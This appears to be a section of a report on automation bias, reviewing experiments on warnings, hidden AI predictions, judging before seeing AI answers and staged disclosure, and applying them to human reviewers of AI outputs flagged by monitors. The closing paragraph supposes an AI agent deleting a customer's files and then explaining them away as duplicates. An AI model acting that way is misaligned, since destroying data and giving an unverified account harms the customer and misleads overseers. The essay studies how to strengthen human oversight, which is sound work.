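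In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those samples. The error rate was 20% among people who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 29% among people who read neither statement. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the error rate from about 30% to 17%.

The third experiment repeated the general warning and added a group that worked without the AI:

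| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |

While the AI was on, R was (32 − 4) / (35 − 4), or 90%, so the warning had hardly any effect. After the researchers switched the AI off, R was 50%. They conclude that the warning helped people stop copying the AI's mistakes, because only the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. If the benefit is real, the warning worked better once people could no longer see the AI's recommendations.

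A short lesson about AI may mainly teach people to distrust it. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Some students had first read about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, while the others had read only a general introduction.

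Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected significantly more of the right answers, 36.8% compared with 19.1%. With so few students, the experiment can't rule out a useful reduction in wrong answers accepted, because the published averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a drop of about 27 points to a rise of 13. The lesson may also have been poor, since students who read it didn't feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations.

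Students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers to the puzzle 69 times but found the right answer themselves only 22 times. Flagging an output would likewise not be enough, because a reviewer who looks again still needs the skill to judge the case.

Other warnings have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which reminders to verify an AI's answers made people less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones. In another, a short explanation that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on wrong answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. Markings like these show people which answer to check, which may be why they cause less general distrust than a lesson.

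More thorough teaching may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school students used a chatbot for a science task. However, Sánchez describes a trial in which a language model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

Adding an explanation to the AI's answer isn't a reliable fix either. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance. People defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A long explanation that a reviewer has no time to verify could therefore make a flagged answer more persuasive.

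### Showing the flag but hiding the answer

Exposure control means hiding or delaying a biasing item instead of asking people to correct for it afterwards. Bondi and colleagues tested it directly by separating the flag from the AI's answer. People judged whether an animal was present in 80 difficult photographs from wildlife cameras. For each photograph, they saw a message that the AI had deferred to a human, the AI's prediction, both, or neither.

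People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. However, the researchers had chosen photographs on which the AI was right only half the time, no better than chance. This made hiding its predictions look more helpful than it would if the AI were usually right.

Hiding answers had a less simple effect on doctors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI made a separate prediction for each illness. One group saw all the predictions. In the other group, the words "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions and a few right ones. For the illnesses with predictions that the system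 would hide, the results were:

| Outcome | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden, with a notice | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| Treating an illness the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% | 7% |
| Failing to treat an illness the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% | 110% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the illness was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they knew it wasn't one. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still shown may have made the other illnesses easier to think of.

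The notice seemed to do less harm to clinicians who had used AI before. They missed treatments 2 percentage points more often than without AI, compared with 13 points for the other clinicians. But they were also more likely to be physicians, so their experience with AI may not be the reason. Every clinician also did the no-AI cases first, so tiredness may explain part of the decline in both groups.

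One possible improvement is to hide all the AI's predictions about a patient when the system flags any of them. The clinician would then have no partial list to complete. This is an inference from the difference between the two experiments, neither of which tested it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can instead record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 150 Spanish adults read witness statements about three fictional crimes and rated the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the wrong verdict on the third case. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before giving their own judgement, and the other half gave their judgement first.

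Of the people who judged the third case before seeing the AI's wrong verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the verdict first. The people who judged first then saw the verdict and could confirm or change their judgement, after which only 43.2% of them were right. Most of the loss of accuracy still occurred when people recorded a judgement first, because they could revise it.

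Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict when asked to confirm or change it, but many of the others also answered incorrectly. They must have chosen "medium", as someone torn between the evidence and the AI might. An employer who monitored only how often staff agreed with the AI would miss this influence.

The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, confirmed that wrong AI verdicts distorted later judgements. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated innocent defendants at 28.2 after seeing a wrong verdict and 18.1 before seeing one. Final decisions were again about equally poor whether people saw the AI's verdict first or judged first. Among those who saw the verdict first, 29.5% correctly decided all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 31.3% of those who judged first.

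Other experiments have found more benefit in having people judge before they see the AI's output. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then made a final one. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose an ingredient to replace in a meal. Wrong AI suggestions misled them less if they had made their own choice first, but still misled them to some extent.

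### One case in two orders

Suppose 100 reviewers each judge the same defendant. The witness statements clearly point to innocence, but an AI rates him as probably guilty and a monitor flags the rating as suspect. Some reviewers see the rating and the flag before judging him. Others record their own judgement first, then see both and make a final decision.

Agudo and colleagues' first experiment measured the influence of a wrong rating without a flag. The effect of adding a flag has to be inferred from other experiments. A flag might leave 90% of the rating's influence, the share that remained after the general warning in the third tissue experiment, or only 37%, the share that remained after the specific deepfake warning on the bribe confession.

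| Effect of the flag | Correct final decisions, rating first | Correct final decisions, own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| No flag (measured) | 37 | 43 |
| Flag leaves 90% of the influence | 40 | 46 |
| Flag leaves 37% of the influence | 55 | 58 |
| Reviewer never sees the rating (measured) | 66 | 66 |

Whether reviewers judge before or after seeing the rating matters less than whether their first judgement is final. If they can revise it after seeing the rating, judging first adds at most six correct decisions in this example, which could be due to chance. If the first judgement is final, 66 of the 100 reviewers are right without the flag.

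This looks different when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw the AI's verdict first judged both of the correct-AI cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. If the two cases were equally difficult and people's answers to them were independent, this implies about 79% and 59% correct per case. The best policy then depends on how often the flagged outputs are actually wrong:

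| Flagged outputs that are wrong | Correct decisions per 100, output first | Correct decisions per 100, own judgement stands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 60 |
| 40% | 62 | 62 |
| 90% | 41 | 66 |

By this rough estimate, hiding flagged outputs helps only when more than about 40% of them are wrong. The threshold would be closer to 20% in the second experiment, where right verdicts helped much less. These figures leave out the effect of the flag itself, which would reduce the influence of wrong outputs and probably of right ones too. An organisation can estimate its own threshold by checking a sample of flagged outputs against the correct answers.

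### Revealing information in stages

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of judging first, called *linear sequential unmasking*. A fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before she sees the suspect's print. Otherwise, she might find features in a smudged mark because she has just seen them in the print. She has to document any later changes to her notes. She doesn't learn about evidence that is irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, until she has finished, if at all.

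Even experts seem to need this protection. In a 2006 study by Dror and colleagues, five fingerprint examiners unknowingly re-examined pairs of prints they had matched years earlier. This time they were told that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification, and four of the five no longer declared a match. The study was tiny, and although it shows that context influences experts, it does not measure how much of that influence staged disclosure removes.

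A reviewer of AI outputs could follow similar stages. She would examine the original evidence and record her judgement and reasons before seeing the AI's answer, which could carry the flag. She would see the AI's explanation last. If she changed her mind, she would have to name the fact that persuaded her, such as a test result she had overlooked. The AI's confidence alone would not be a good enough reason.

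The record also lets a supervisor see what the AI changed. But Agudo and colleagues' participants abandoned good judgements minutes after recording them, so the record probably has to come with a rule that makes changes harder. Such a rule has a drawback, because reviewers who have committed themselves in writing may defend a mistake when the AI is right. Staged disclosure also requires deciding what counts as evidence. For instance, a doctor can't assess a scan properly without some of the patient's history.

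### Separating the person who screens from the person who decides

One person can read the flagged output while another makes the decision. In some forensic laboratories, a case manager who knows the whole case gives the examiner only the information the examiner needs. In a welfare office, a screener could read a flagged fraud report that mentions an undeclared bank account. The screener would then ask the decision-maker to check the account records, without passing on the AI's conclusion.

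The screener may still be biased and may pass on only the facts that support the AI. Having the screener list evidence on both sides in a fixed form would reduce this risk, though that is also an inference. The arrangement takes two people's time, and the decision-maker may miss useful information that the screener thought unimportant.

Agudo and colleagues propose instead that a person judge first, the AI give a second opinion to catch human mistakes, and an independent auditor or committee examine any disagreement. This makes use of the AI's good advice while preventing the first person from simply deferring to it. However, the auditor also sees the AI's answer and could be influenced by it. Hiding which assessment came from the AI might help, but Agudo and colleagues tested neither this nor their overall proposal.

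The AI Act requires a second person only when a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a crowd, identifies someone. At least two competent people must then separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, the number of overseers is a design choice, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists it among the questions that developers of hiring software should answer.

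Two people who both start from the system's match can make the same mistake, because the match anchors both of them. They would be more independent if each picked the person from several similar faces without knowing the system's choice. If each reviewer were right 66% of the time, as with the fictional crimes, two independent reviewers would both be wrong in about 12% of cases (0.34 × 0.34). In practice the figure would be higher, because some cases are hard for everyone.

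### What does exposure control cost?

The most serious drawback of hiding AI output from overseers is that good advice goes unused. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, reviewed by Sánchez, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. It also reduced the work of reading the scans by 44%. Hiding the AI findings from all radiologists to protect their independence would have lost those benefits.

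People can also fail to benefit from good advice they see. In another trial in Sánchez's review, doctors scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis before consulting the AI could make this worse.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer takes longer, but reviewers can limit the extra time by doing this only for flagged cases. Suppose a reviewer needs 10 minutes to judge a case from scratch and 3 minutes to check an AI's answer. If a monitor flags 5% of cases and she judges only those from scratch, her average time per case rises from 3 minutes to 3.35. If she judged every case from scratch, it would rise to 10.

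However, this way of saving time reveals the flag. If reviewers have to judge before seeing the AI's answer only in flagged cases, they will learn that the answer is suspect, and the clinicians' missed treatments suggest that even an uninformative notice can change decisions. An organisation could withhold the answer at first in an equal number of randomly chosen unflagged cases, which would bring the average to 3.7 minutes. Those cases would also show how reviewers perform without AI.

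Reviewers need that practice because they can't protect anyone if their own judgement has deteriorated. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors performing bowel examinations without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something other than AI may have caused the decline.

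### Do these findings apply to safety reviewers?

Few studies test people trained to review the behaviour of AI systems, so applying these results to them is an inference. Safety reviewers differ from students solving puzzles in ways that could help them. They expect some outputs to be misleading, they see similar problems repeatedly, and they may face consequences for missing one. Results from experienced brain-scan readers suggest that expertise can protect people from false findings, but Dratsch's results with radiologists suggest that this protection can fail.

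Feedback may matter more than general experience. The detective game that reduced confirmation bias showed players their errors and let them try again. Safety reviewers rarely get such feedback, because often nobody knows for certain whether an AI's explanation was honest. Their managers could add past cases with established answers to the review queue and tell reviewers afterwards how they did. Managers should reward correct judgments, since a reviewer who earns credit only for catching bad outputs has a reason to reject good ones.

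Just as a content moderator has to see the post, a safety reviewer has to see the behaviour she is judging. If an AI agent deleted a customer's files, the deletion is the evidence, but she can wait to read the agent's explanation that the files were duplicates. She can first check the record of what the agent did, decide whether the deletion was acceptable on the known facts, and write down what would change her mind. Then she can read the explanation and verify it by looking for the duplicates.
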